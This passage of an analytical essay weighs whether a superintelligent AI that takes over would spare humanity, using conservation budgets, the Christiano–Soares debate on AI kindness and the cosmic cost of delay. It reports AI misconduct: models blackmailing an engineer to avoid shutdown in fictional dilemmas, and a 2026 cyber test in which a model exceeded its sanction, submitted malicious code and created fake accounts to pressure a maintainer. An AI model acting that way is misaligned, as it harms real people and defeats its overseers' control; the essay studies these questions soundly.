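The middle rows stretch survey results far beyond the range they came from, and the costs are made up. But regardless of the made-up figures, the formula implies that the AI keeps everyone if doing so costs less than *a* times the most it would pay. With the birds' elasticity, that means less than about 2 per cent of its maximum. Paul Christiano and others who think humanity would be extremely cheap to keep can therefore accept that concern grows very slowly with numbers, but not that it doesn't grow at all. If it didn't grow, the AI would do better to keep only a remnant, however little it cost to keep everyone, and that remnant might be no bigger than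 a population needs to be to persist.

The calculation also assumes that preserving each additional person takes more resources. If the AI gives up energy mainly by leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere so that sunlight reaches Earth, preserving a thousand people there takes nearly as much energy as preserving eight billion. An AI whose concern doesn't grow with the number of people could then save much energy only by moving the few it kept somewhere smaller.

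We don't know whether an AI would share the human pattern. If Kahneman is right, the pattern comes from the way people picture a single bird, and a superintelligence might not have that habit. Greater intelligence still would not guarantee concern for numbers. Shoppers might have revised their offers if they had seen all three versions of the bird questionnaire together, because they had not thought about how many birds were dying. But an AI that wanted only for some humans to exist could know exactly how many people were alive and still have no reason to keep more than a few.

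## What conservation costs and what people spend

Premise 1 is about what humans spend, so budgets test it better than surveys do. Budgets can also show whether people give weaker creatures much more than Paul Christiano's millionth. The world economy produces about $115 trillion a year, and a millionth of that is $115 million, or less than one and a half cents per person.

### Pricing the rescue of threatened species

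In 2010 the world's governments promised to prevent the extinction of known threatened species by 2020, without knowing what that would cost. *Financial Costs of Meeting Global Biodiversity Conservation Targets* (McCarthy et al., 2012) estimated the cost using data on birds, the best-known class of animals. The team sampled 211 threatened species and, according to BirdLife, the bird conservation body that co-led the work, surveyed 236 experts on them. The experts estimated how much people had recently spent on each species and what it would cost to move it down one Red List category within ten years.

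The team then built a statistical model that predicts the cost of conserving a bird species from the size of its breeding range, its dependence on forest, and the wealth and price levels of the countries it breeds in. For all 1,115 species in the study, the model gave a median annual cost of $848,000 per species and an annual total of $1.23 billion, in 2012 dollars. The total fell to $0.875 billion after accounting for the fact that one reserve can shelter several threatened species.

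To cover other animals and plants, the team relied on two ratios. The Red List had about 12 other threatened species for every threatened bird, and records from New Zealand suggested that a bird costs 4.2 times as much as a typical species of another kind. The bill for all known threatened species is then

1 + 12 / 4.2 ≈ 3.9

times the bill for birds, or $3.41 billion to $4.76 billion a year. The second ratio comes from 664 species in a single country, so this part of the estimate is much weaker than the part about birds.

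Between 1988 and 2008, conservationists moved 25 threatened bird species to a lower category of threat, at a median cost of $219,000 a year, about a quarter of the model's median estimate. McCarthy's team suggests that people may have tackled the easier cases first. Three-quarters of the 25 species, compared with about a third of all threatened birds, also lived on oceanic islands, where ranges are small and conservation is cheap.

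Protecting sites costs far more. The same team estimated the cost of protecting 11,731 sites that matter most to birds, about half of which had no protection at all. Managing all of them would cost about $14 billion a year, and compensating people for farmland taken out of use would cost another $50.7 billion. Adding important sites for other animals and plants raised the total to $76.1 billion.

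Thirteen years later, Ward, Possingham and colleagues (2025), in *The estimated cost of preventing extinction and progressing recovery*, costed 99 of the Australian government's 110 priority species, leaving out ten marine species and a migratory shorebird. They started from the Red List's thresholds rather than asking experts for a price. A species counts as critically endangered if its population has fallen by 80 per cent, so they assumed that managing 20 per cent of its range would keep it from declining further. The koala's range covers about 760,000 square kilometres, so its target was 152,000, an area larger than England. The minimum target was 100 square kilometres, or the whole range if that was smaller.

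Next they overlaid maps of each species' habitat with maps of threats such as weeds, grazing, fire and cleared land. They then priced the work of dealing with each threat in each square kilometre, including rent for farmland. A computer program searched for a cheap set of squares that met every target, counting the cost only once when the same work helped several species.

| Aim for the 99 species | Cost per year for 30 years | Share of Australia's output | Species that cannot get there |
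|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | A$15.6 billion | 0.6% | 0 |
| Move down one category | A$103.7 billion | 4.1% | 6 |
| Leave the threatened list | A$157.7 billion | 6.2% | 16 |

Ward and colleagues describe the smallest sum as comparable to 1 per cent of Australia's output, but it is 0.6 per cent of the A$2.55 trillion they give for that output. It also buys less than it may seem to, because a species that is still critically endangered after 30 years counts as a success.

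The 16 species in the last row cannot fully recover, but the study found that enough money could prevent all of them from going extinct. The Christmas Island goshawk, for instance, could never number more than 1,000 mature birds. Ward's employer, Griffith University, quotes her as saying that the mountain-top nursery frog and a freshwater fish, the Swan galaxias, need conservation outside the wild. Preventing the frog's extinction would cost about A$410,000, compared with A$3.7 billion for the koala, so a species with poor prospects in the wild can still be very cheap to save.

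### Why the two estimates are so far apart

Preventing the extinction of 99 Australian species would cost about US$10 billion a year at the exchange rate Ward and colleagues use. That is more than twice McCarthy's highest figure for every known threatened species on Earth, even though McCarthy's 2012 estimate was for the more ambitious aim of moving species down a threat category. Doing the same for the Australian species would cost A$103.7 billion, or about US$700 million per species. After inflation, that is some 500 times the average for a bird in the 2012 study.

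Much of the gap comes from restoring habitat, which accounts for A$8.3 billion of the A$15.6 billion in the Australian estimate for preventing extinction. Captive breeding, moving animals to new sites and other emergency measures come to A$14 million, less than a thousandth of the total. McCarthy's experts included site protection, which made up about half of their costs, but they priced the least that would get a bird reclassified. The 2012 study put most of the cost of land in its separate estimate for sites.

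An earlier Australian estimate shows how much the method matters. In 2019 Brendan Wintle (also one of Ward's co-authors) and colleagues estimated that halting extinctions among Australia's roughly 2,000 threatened species would cost US$1.27 billion a year. They based this on American spending on individual species, which leaves out large-scale restoration and threat control. When Ward and colleagues extended their own method to about the same number of species, they got A$63.3 billion, around 30 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

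Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their area rule may require too much land, especially for plants that can persist in small patches, so the newer figure may overstate what survival costs. Under their method, saving the forked spyridium, a small shrub in western Victoria, means restoring 2,500 square kilometres of woodland and controlling a root disease, at A$1.8 billion a year. They think weeding, keeping livestock out and planting new patches could probably keep the species alive for much less. Letting cleared land regrow by itself would cut the cost for all 99 species to A$7.4 billion, though they say this would be closer to "delaying extinctions" than halting them. Keeping a species alive is therefore much cheaper than restoring its former landscape, and the "cost of saving a species" can refer to either.

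### World spending and the funding gap

Estimates of what the world spends on nature have risen, partly because later ones count more kinds of spending. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated biodiversity spending at $78 billion to $91 billion a year for 2015 to 2017, most of it spent by governments in their own countries. *Financing Nature*, a 2020 report by the Paulson Institute and two partners, estimated $124 billion to $143 billion for 2019, according to Altiorem's *Financing nature*. The UN Environment Programme counts $220 billion in 2023, as Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* reports, but that figure is for "nature-based solutions", a term that covers work with ecosystems that also serves human needs, such as restoring mangroves to protect a town from storms.

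The *funding gap* is the difference between what the world spends on biodiversity and what it would need to spend to reverse its decline. The Paulson Institute (2025) puts the gap at $942 billion a year, up from $711 billion in 2020. BusinessGreen's *BloombergNEF* attributes the increase to investment growing more slowly than prices. The institute thinks reforms to farming, fishing and forestry subsidies could close half the gap.

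Governments have promised much less than that. In 2022 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that nearly every country has joined, set a target of raising at least $200 billion a year by 2030 from public and private sources. Of that, rich countries were to send poorer ones at least $20 billion a year by 2025 and $30 billion by 2030. In February 2025 the members adopted a strategy for raising the money. The OECD's *The biodiversity finance landscape and policy context* describes it as a mix of public funds, private investment, philanthropy and development-bank lending.

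Rich countries had missed the $20 billion target by the time governments met again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that governments agreed on criteria for a permanent funding mechanism after 2030 but did not create the new fund that biodiverse countries have demanded since 2022. Countries not on the list of donors may "signal interest" in joining. Governments also adopted the Yerevan Pathway, a set of priorities for speeding up work before 2030. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists nearly $2 billion in new funding announced at the meeting.

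The table compares these sums with world output, which was about $75 trillion in 2012, $78 trillion in 2015–17, $88 trillion in 2019 and $107 trillion in 2023. The last two rows use the current figure of $115 trillion.

| What the money is for | Billion dollars a year | Millionths of world output |
|---|---|---|
| **Spent** | | |
| Biodiversity, 2015–17 | 78–91 | 1,000–1,200 |
| Biodiversity, 2019 | 124–143 | 1,400–1,600 |
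| Nature-based solutions, 2023 | 220 | 2,100 |
| **Needed or promised** | | |
| Moving all known threatened species down a category (2012 estimate) | 3.4–4.8 | 45–63 |
| Protecting important sites on land (2012 estimate) | 76.1 | 1,000 |
| Governments' target for 2030 | 200 | 1,700 |
| Funding gap, 2025 | 942 | 8,200 |

On the broadest reading, Christiano's claim holds easily, since humanity spends over a thousand times his threshold on nature. But the first row gives us reason to doubt that reading. The 2012 study estimated that looking after both threatened species and important sites would cost about $78 billion a year, once the overlap is removed, and the world was already spending at least that much on biodiversity in 2015–17. Yet the same study found that conservation funding needed to grow at least tenfold. The spending figure and the tenfold shortfall can both be right only if most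 of what the OECD counts goes to something other than those species and sites.

### How much is for the animals' own sake

The world totals include a lot of money spent for people's own benefit, as when a coastal town protects its whales for the tourists. A water company, for instance, may protect a forest and its birds only to keep a reservoir clean. Campaigners often appeal to such benefits. In the University of Cambridge announcement of the 2012 study, Stuart Butchart of BirdLife calls the sums "investments, not bills", because nature benefits people by pollinating crops and limiting climate change.

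The totals don't record why people spent the money, so we can only put bounds on the share that comes from concern for the creatures themselves. A millionth of world output in 2019 was $88 million, and the lower estimate of biodiversity spending that year was $124 billion. Humanity therefore spent more than a millionth of its output out of such concern if at least one dollar in 1,400 was for the creatures' own sake. It would be surprising if the share were lower, given how many charities raise money for animals their donors will never see.

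A stricter measure counts only money for threatened species. McCarthy's figures imply that people were spending $106 million to $150 million a year on threatened birds, or 1.4 to 2 millionths of world output in 2012. This was about 12 per cent of what the birds needed, and most of it went to a few species. If people funded the same share of other threatened species' needs, the total for all threatened species was $410 million to $570 million a year, or 5 to 8 millionths of world output.

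People may have spent even some of that money for other reasons. Only a fifth of the costs in the bird study were for measures specific to one species, such as captive breeding, and much of the rest was for protecting sites, which may also supply water or attract tourists. Counting only a fifth of the spending leaves 1.1 to 1.5 millionths. This is probably too low, since people also buy land purely to save the animals on it, and the count leaves out everything people do for animals that aren't threatened. Still, the evidence for "much more than a millionth" depends on money that people spent for mixed reasons.

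Australia does better. Spending on the recovery of all its threatened species was about A$122 million in 2019, roughly 50 millionths of national output. Mongabay's *Bezos Earth Fund and partners pledge $500m for threatened species recovery* (2026) describes a new alliance of nine funders that has promised more than $500 million over five years to some of the world's most threatened plants and animals. That is about $100 million a year, just under a millionth of world output. With a second alliance of the same size, the combined spending would pass Christiano's threshold without any help from governments.

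Budgets also understate what people give up, because they omit most of the income that reserves could have earned from farming or timber. The governments that set the $200 billion target also agreed to conserve 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, according to AsiaOne's *Countries reach COP17 deal to speed up biodiversity action* (2026). If they succeed, they will have committed a far larger share of humanity's resources than any conservation budget does. But much of that land may be set aside for reasons other than protecting species. Ward and colleagues propose managing an area to move Australia's priority species down a threat category, and only 8 per cent of that area is already conservation land.

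People also spend heavily on activities that destroy habitat. The UN Environment Programme puts finance for activities that harm nature at $7.3 trillion in 2023, nearly 7 per cent of world output, including $2.4 trillion in public subsidies. Christiano's claim is only about what humanity would give, and few of the people behind the $7.3 trillion want to harm animals. But a species that loses its forest to a subsidised plantation is harmed even if nobody intended it. An AI could likewise give humans a few millionths of its resources while using the rest in ways that killed them.

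A gift of more than a millionth may still be too small. On the 2012 figures, people gave threatened species perhaps 5 to 8 millionths of world output, when moving them all down one threat category would have taken 45 to 63 millionths. A superintelligence exactly as generous to humans would give enough to keep everyone alive only if that took less than about 5 millionths of its resources, roughly a tenth of the share that threatened species needed from us.

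## Whether an AI would care about humans at all

Human spending on threatened species is relevant to humanity's prospects only if a superintelligence would share a little of that generosity. Premise 2 requires only slight concern for humans, and Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 LessWrong exchange with Nate Soares that an AI could well have it.

### Christiano's case

Christiano uses *kindness* narrowly, to mean the share of its resources an agent would spend on helping weaker beings that already exist get what they want. Someone who is kind to cows in this sense wants the actual cows to get what they want, and tries not to do anything to them that they would find perverse if they understood it. Someone who only likes how cows look is not kind in this sense, because they could replace every cow with a prettier cow-shaped object. Soares calls the same disposition *pseudokindness*, because he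 thinks "kindness" has too many other associations. Christiano is interested only in tiny amounts of kindness, enough for an AI to go to trivial trouble for a weak species but not to make a large sacrifice for it.

Paul Christiano reads Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky as giving a 90 per cent chance that an AI would spend less than a trillionth of its resources on preserving humanity. Humans are the only smart minds anyone has observed, and by his estimate they spend more than a millionth of their resources on preserving other species. Anyone confident that an AI will spend less than a trillionth must therefore expect it to be at least a million times less kind than humans, and Christiano asks what makes humans so unusual.

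Human preferences are a jumble that varies between people and within each person. If an AI's preferences are a jumble too, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. Suppose an AI has *m* preferences of equal weight, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being a wish that existing weaker beings get what they want. The chance that at least one is kind is

1 − 0.999^*m*.

That is 0.1 per cent for a single preference, 63 per cent for a thousand and over 99.99 per cent for ten thousand. Each of ten thousand preferences has a weight of one ten-thousandth, still far more than a trillionth.

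The argument's weak point is its assumption that the preferences are independent. Christiano says that the chances improve only as the preferences become less correlated. A single training process shapes all of an AI's preferences, and if that process never produces kind ones, having more preferences doesn't help. An AI with many preferences also has many chances to acquire one against having humans around.

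Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would be such a jumble. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, they agree that people can come to care slightly about almost anything. Their book includes a parable about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest, and they expect at least one reader to carry forty-one stones indoors to prove a point. But they guess that this tendency is a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and tribal ancestry, and that an AI would not pick up preferences from whatever appears in its training text. If it did, they add, it would care about Hell as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards things people praise.

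Christiano also argues that such a small amount of kindness would be hard to lose. Selection barely acts against it, because an AI that gives away a millionth of its resources performs almost exactly as well as one that gives away nothing, though fierce competition between AIs might change that. By the same reasoning, selection for it is also weak. The kindness has to arise as a by-product of something else, and whether it does depends on what Christiano calls the idiosyncrasies and *inductive biases* of minds. An inductive bias is a learning process's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

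He sees several possible sources of such a by-product in AI. Developers reward models for doing things people like and for appearing kind, and the models also learn by imitating people, who are kind to some degree. He thinks that, if anything, humans had stronger incentives to be unkind than today's models do. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, similarly suggests that training on human text might leave an AI with about as much concern for humanity as people would have for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which they probably wouldn't want to let die out.

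Imitating humans may not be enough to make an AI care about them, however. One contributor to a later LessWrong discussion pointed out that humanity has produced both St Francis, who preached to animals, and Hitler, and that people's kindness often doesn't extend beyond their own group. A model that can imitate people in general can imitate any of them. Christiano's argument depends on the AI wanting people to do well, which is different from being able to imitate someone who does.

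Two other contributors traced much of the disagreement to how training is likely to go wrong. An AI might learn a distorted version of what its developers wanted, which could still include some concern for people. Or it might behave well in training only because doing so served some unrelated goal, in which case it might not care about people at all.

### A target drawn around the arrow

Critics suspect Christiano of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. On their view, humans treat kindness as an important trait and expect to find it elsewhere because they happen to be kind themselves, much as a species obsessed with stones might expect AIs to care about stones.

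Christiano agrees that it would be a mistake to argue that AIs will probably like art because humans do, since the topic would have been chosen only because humans like art. He thinks kindness is different, because any species about to build a powerful AI will wonder whether the AI will kill it. A ruthless species would wonder too, and its ruthlessness would be evidence that the AI will. Humans would have asked the question whatever they were like, so their being somewhat kind is real evidence that an AI might be kind too, even if it comes from a single case.

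Soares thinks this defence could work for a simple trait, such as a willingness to grant weaker beings any wish within a fixed budget. He is much more sceptical that it works for a disposition to treat them well in ways people would intuitively find reasonable. The more human detail the definition of kindness includes, the more it seems to have been fitted to humans after the fact.

### One case, and a disputed one

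Even if the example wasn't chosen after the fact to fit the conclusion, a single example is weak evidence. Christiano replies that the opposing view has even less support, since anyone who says kindness must be rare among possible minds is guessing about those minds without even one example. Critics sometimes add that nobody knows how to make an AI care about anything in particular. Christiano answers that humans evolved to be kind without any deliberate effort to make them so.

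In Soares's paraphrase of the argument, after seeing one kind species, we might start with a chance of about 50 per cent that the next sort of mind will be kind. Arguments that human kindness depended on peculiar circumstances might reduce that to 10 per cent, but they shouldn't reduce it to 0.1 per cent. Going from 50 to 10 per cent requires evidence that is 9 times as likely if the AI has no kindness as if it has some. Going from 50 to 0.1 per cent requires evidence that is 999 times as likely, and speculation about prehistoric apes is unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

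Soares also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 for all the world's fish to get what they want, but not if he could instead spend that $5 turning them into creatures that understood friendship. Christiano thinks ordinary people would behave better, and would try something else if they saw that the creatures hated the proposed help.

Conservation gives Christiano some support here, because premise 2 requires only a preference for human survival. Whether an AI would care about what humans want is a separate question. One commenter on the exchange observed that people often do a great deal for an endangered species and almost nothing for what its individual members want.

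### Kindness as a series of accidents

Yudkowsky's main argument is that human kindness came from a long series of accidents that no AI will repeat. He and Soares develop it in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page on their book's website. They guess that our ancestors needed to predict one another and tell friends from traitors, and that they evolved a shortcut. Since their brains worked in much the same way, an ape could predict its neighbour by pretending to be that neighbour. But the ape would also feel some of what it imagined. People wince when they see somebody drop a rock on their own toe because imagining the pain makes them feel a little of it.

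AI developers use *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to improve its performance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent can't take evolution's shortcut, because a model doesn't start with a humanlike brain. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn about humans as something unlike itself. They compare people who expect otherwise to someone who knows only biological arms and expects a robot arm to need blood.

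Yudkowsky and Soares think human concern for strangers arose partly by accident. In their account, friendship, romantic love and family love blurred into general goodwill because they evolved before humans were clever enough to handle alliances and kinship by explicit reasoning. An alien species that was better at mathematics might have evolved to value relatives in proportion to shared ancestry, one at 50 per cent and another at 12.5 per cent, and to feel nothing for strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares also think Christian belief in the equality of souls played an important role in the near-abolition of slavery, and they are not sure that people would have come to care about everyone without it. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1 per cent of alien species cared about outsiders, and they think kindness is much less likely to appear in an AI than in an alien society.

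Christiano was answering an earlier version of this argument, with a list of about ten such accidents. He objects that Yudkowsky never shows that the human versions of these circumstances were unusually good at producing kindness. How much the list proves depends on how the items combine. Suppose that each of ten accidents had an even chance of happening. If kindness needed all ten, its probability would be

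(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 per cent.

If any one of them could produce a little kindness, its probability would be

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9 per cent.

Christiano thinks the listed accidents look like separate contributions to human kindness that add up. If so, a longer list makes that kindness seem more ordinary, because other species would have accidents of their own, and the sum of many independent contributions tends to vary less than a single one. He adds that humans can tell relatives from strangers and strong agents from weak ones, yet still care slightly about all of them, so a brain too crude to make those distinctions can't fully explain their kindness.

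The wincing story is harder for Christiano to fit into his argument. If most human sympathy began with one brain using itself as a model of another, the other items on the list may be refinements of that mechanism instead of independent sources. An AI without the mechanism would need some other source. Christiano suggests the pressures of training, and he reports that Yudkowsky expects those to yield the equivalent of "ice cream and condoms". Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food and for sex because these once led to survival and children, and people now satisfy both tastes in ways that defeat the original purpose. Likewise, an AI rewarded for pleasing people might end up wanting something that resembled pleasing people only during training.

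Christiano finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky explains how evolutionary pressures left humans with a kindness that persists in modern conditions, but then assumes that similar or stronger pressures would leave an AI with none. Christiano accepts that the ice-cream argument could lower the chance that an AI is kind to 50 per cent or somewhat less, but says that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

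### Training that continues after a mind becomes clever

Christiano found one objection compelling. Human motives evolved before humans were smart enough to work out what would best spread their genes, so they evolved rough feelings such as sympathy instead. He thinks that if selection had continued as people grew smarter, they would eventually have become less kind. AI developers do continue to train a model as it becomes more capable, which may remove motives it no longer needs.

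Christiano doubts that training would necessarily remove an AI's kindness, because it does so only if kindness is a disadvantage in the tasks that developers set. Kindness wouldn't hurt a model that is learning to prove theorems, but a model that is learning to break into computer networks might score lower whenever it hesitated to harm a bystander. Christiano concedes that an AI will eventually stop being kind if developers train it for long enough on cases where kindness is a serious liability. But an AI that gave people only a millionth of the weight it gave its task would almost never hesitate, so even that training might take a long time to remove its concern for them.

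Another participant said the exchange had raised their estimate of how often evolved aliens would be kind, but not their estimate for AI. They expected AIs to become capable of taking over before kindness formed in them. Researchers might find that such an AI behaved kindly, and even that part of it correctly represented what kindness is, although the AI did not value kindness itself.

### Whether concern would survive reflection

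Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that an AI's concern for people would last even if training produced it. Kindness in Christiano's sense favours weak beings that happen to exist already. A superintelligence could create other minds, and might question why beings alive in 2022 should take priority over ones it would like better. Habryka thinks it more likely than not that he himself would stop favouring existing beings if he thought about it long enough. An AI that cared about something human-like might also prefer an exaggerated ideal to real people. He speculates that a language model, for example, might favour minds better than ours at producing internet text.

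Christiano took this to mean that thoughtful agents would abandon the people in front of them for the sake of some impartial calculation. Habryka replied that he meant something broader, that ideas like "agent", "weak", "existing" and "preferences" may be so confused that a wiser mind would stop using them, as most people have stopped worrying about what the gods of the sky want. That neglect might shock someone from an earlier age, but it doesn't feel harsh to modern people.

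People stopped providing for sky gods largely because they concluded that the gods didn't exist. A superintelligence won't conclude that about humans, but it might conclude that humans don't want things in any sense it cares about. Habryka has something like this in mind, since he says he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something.

Ryan Greenblatt answered that if Habryka is right, humans who thought carefully would let humanity die out to free resources for something else, which he finds implausible. He could imagine choosing, on reflection, to end existing copies of himself for this purpose, but partly because he already accepts that outcome for himself. He would probably still want to keep alive anyone who preferred to go on living, and he expects most humans or aliens to feel the same. He also expects some to make binding commitments before they finish reflecting,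 so their earlier preferences would still matter. Christiano likewise does not believe that people would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing beings given time to think.

Habryka's argument doesn't easily support a confident prediction of extinction, because he is unsure where reflection leads. He expects it to take different minds in unpredictable directions, few of which may lead to a concern for existing humans that he would recognise. But Christiano's argument requires an AI to devote only a trillionth of its resources to such a concern, and an unpredictable process could leave an AI with that much concern. Yudkowsky and Soares also mostly expect an AI to lose any such concern once it begins to reflect and modify itself.

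### How likely the participants think it is

The numbers that people give in this debate often describe different events.

| Who | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, as Christiano reports him | An alien species is kind | 5% |
| Yudkowsky, as Christiano reports him | An AI made by machine learning is kind | About 0% |
| Christiano | An AI made by machine learning is kind | About 50%, or somewhat lower |
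| Soares, late in the exchange | An AI keeps existing humans but warps them | At least 0.1% |
| Greenblatt | An AI that takes over has at least a small motive to keep humans alive | About 85% |
| Greenblatt | An AI that takes over has a large motive to keep humans alive | About 30% |
| A reader of Greenblatt's notes | An AI that takes over cares even a little about keeping humans, for any reason | At most 10–15% |

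Greenblatt's estimate of 85 per cent, from his notes for Redwood Research, covers both kindness and cases in which the AI keeps humans alive because some other powerful being would reward it. He counts a motive as large if it has more than a thousandth of the weight of the AI's aims. The reader who answered him assigned only about 1 per cent to preferences the AI acquired in training, and most of the rest to future trade with aliens.

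That reader also argued that a takeover is evidence against concern for humans. Making an AI care about humans in a way that holds up under extreme intelligence would require alignment work to go very well, and if it had, there would probably have been no takeover. So even if many AIs are slightly kind, those that seize power may come disproportionately from the unkind ones. Christiano could reply that slight kindness would not stop an AI from seizing power, because it would have so much more to gain. If he is right, a takeover is evidence against strong concern for humans, but little evidence about whether the AI would spend a trillionth of its resources on them.

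Soares's view shifted a little during the exchange. He began by guessing that there are so many ways to "care" about weak agents that humans would end up dead, although he wasn't sure his confidence was above 90 per cent. Later he said the conversation was moving him somewhat towards a different outcome, in which a misaligned AI keeps existing people but warps them in a direction it prefers. He allowed that preferences about existing agents might be a common result of haphazard training, and that this supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000. He did not state a final view. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, he and Yudkowsky still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

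### Evidence from present models

Researchers can now test some of the assumptions about training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with fictional dilemmas in which Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, could do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained an older Claude model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but this lowered its average rate of misconduct across three dilemmas only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best result from the direct approach, about 1 per cent, with a twenty-eighth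 as much training text. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misconduct on audits that the researchers had kept separate.

This modestly supports Christiano, because it shows that training can instil good conduct that carries over to situations unlike the training examples. But the same researchers found that Claude misbehaved considerably more in one of the dilemmas when the story gave the AI another name, so some of its good behaviour evidently did not carry over fully from the character called Claude to other roles. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that safety researchers increasingly need to study what happens inside models to anticipate how training will shape their alignment. Lindsey also worries that reading a model's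 outputs will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

A less encouraging case was a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran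 the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

These results suggest that a model can recognise that its actions would hurt someone and still take them, but they don't show that the model had no concern at all. An AI that gave people a millionth of the weight it gave its task would hurt them too, because the task would outweigh the harm. To detect slight concern, researchers would need to offer a model two equally easy ways to succeed, only one of which hurts somebody, and see whether it reliably chose the harmless one. Even then, the model might choose that option only because training had rewarded it for looking considerate.

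A superintelligence would also have options that nobody can give a model in a test today. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against assuming that a model that acts nicely 95 per cent of the time is 95 per cent nice and would leave humanity a respectable share of the future. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), is very worried about later systems even though he thinks highly of Claude 3 Opus. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he says it would be a close call whether he preferred what Claude 3 Opus would want after extended reflection or what a median human would, and that he would probably pick Claude.

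## What keeping humans alive would cost a superintelligence

Premise 3 is that a superintelligence would give up very little to keep humans alive. Paul Christiano guesses that it would give up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Although nobody has built a superintelligence, most of the calculation requires only ordinary physics and an assumption about how fast an AI's industry would grow.

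### Energy for people and for their planet

The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Earth intercepts a little under half a billionth of that, or some 170,000 terawatts, which is what Eliezer Yudkowsky's superintelligence would lose by leaving a gap in its Dyson sphere. Hardly any of that light ends up in human bodies. In the same essay, on the site of MIRI, Yudkowsky points out that a person runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts:

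(8 × 10¹¹) / (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

of the Sun's output. Feeding people takes more than that, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them. If an AI grew food under lamps, and 1 per cent of the light became food, it would need 80 terawatts. Running today's entire economy takes another 20 or so. The total is still less than a thousandth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and the rest goes to warming the planet and keeping everything else on it alive.

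These are shares of one star's output, and an AI able to build a Dyson sphere might not stop at one star. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could send self-copying probes to other galaxies. It would take Mercury apart over 31 years and turn the material into a swarm of mirrors and collectors. No more than about six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch small probes to every galaxy they could reach at 99 per cent of the speed of light, about 4.13 billion galaxies. If each has as many stars as the Milky Way, roughly 250 billion, they hold about 10²¹ stars, and an AI that left the Sun alone forever would give up one part in 10²¹. An AI with ambitions on that scale would need the Sun mainly as its first source of power, and would lose far more by starting late than by going without one star's light.

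### The price of a month

An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so sparing it would slow the AI down. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thinks it would be hours or days if progress were much faster, as MIRI expects. Ryan Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, expects a delay of less than a month and considers a year very unlikely. He also thinks this delay is probably the largest part of what the AI would give up to keep humans alive.

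Delay is costly because galaxies are moving out of reach. As Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains, the space between groups of galaxies is stretching at an accelerating rate, so light that leaves Earth today can never get to a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats this radius, which it puts at 16.6 billion light years, as a travel budget that anything time-consuming draws down. A year's wait uses up one light year of the budget, the distance light would have covered in that time. Because a sphere's volume depends on the cube of its radius, the share of volume lost is three times the share of radius lost:

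3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, close to the "one part in five billion" that *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives for the yearly loss.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| One hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Two days | 1 × 10⁻¹² (a trillionth) |
| One month | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Five and a half years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ (a billionth) |

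Christiano's range of a trillionth to a billionth therefore corresponds to a delay of two days to five and a half years, and his guess of a month is well within that range. A month's delay would lose the AI about a sixteenth of one galaxy out of 4.13 billion, or some 16 billion stars. That is a large loss in absolute terms but a tiny share, even by human standards of generosity. An AI that gave up 5 millionths of its galaxies, the low estimate of the share of world output that people gave to threatened species, could wait about 27,000 years.

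Using slower ships makes little difference. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched at half the speed of light can travel about 4 billion light years. A year's delay shortens that by at most half a light year, so the share lost is at most about twice the figure for light. A late start also wastes starlight. The Sun has about 5 billion years left to shine, so an AI that reaches every star with that long left a month late misses about one part in 60 billion of the remaining light, which roughly doubles the loss from a month's delay.

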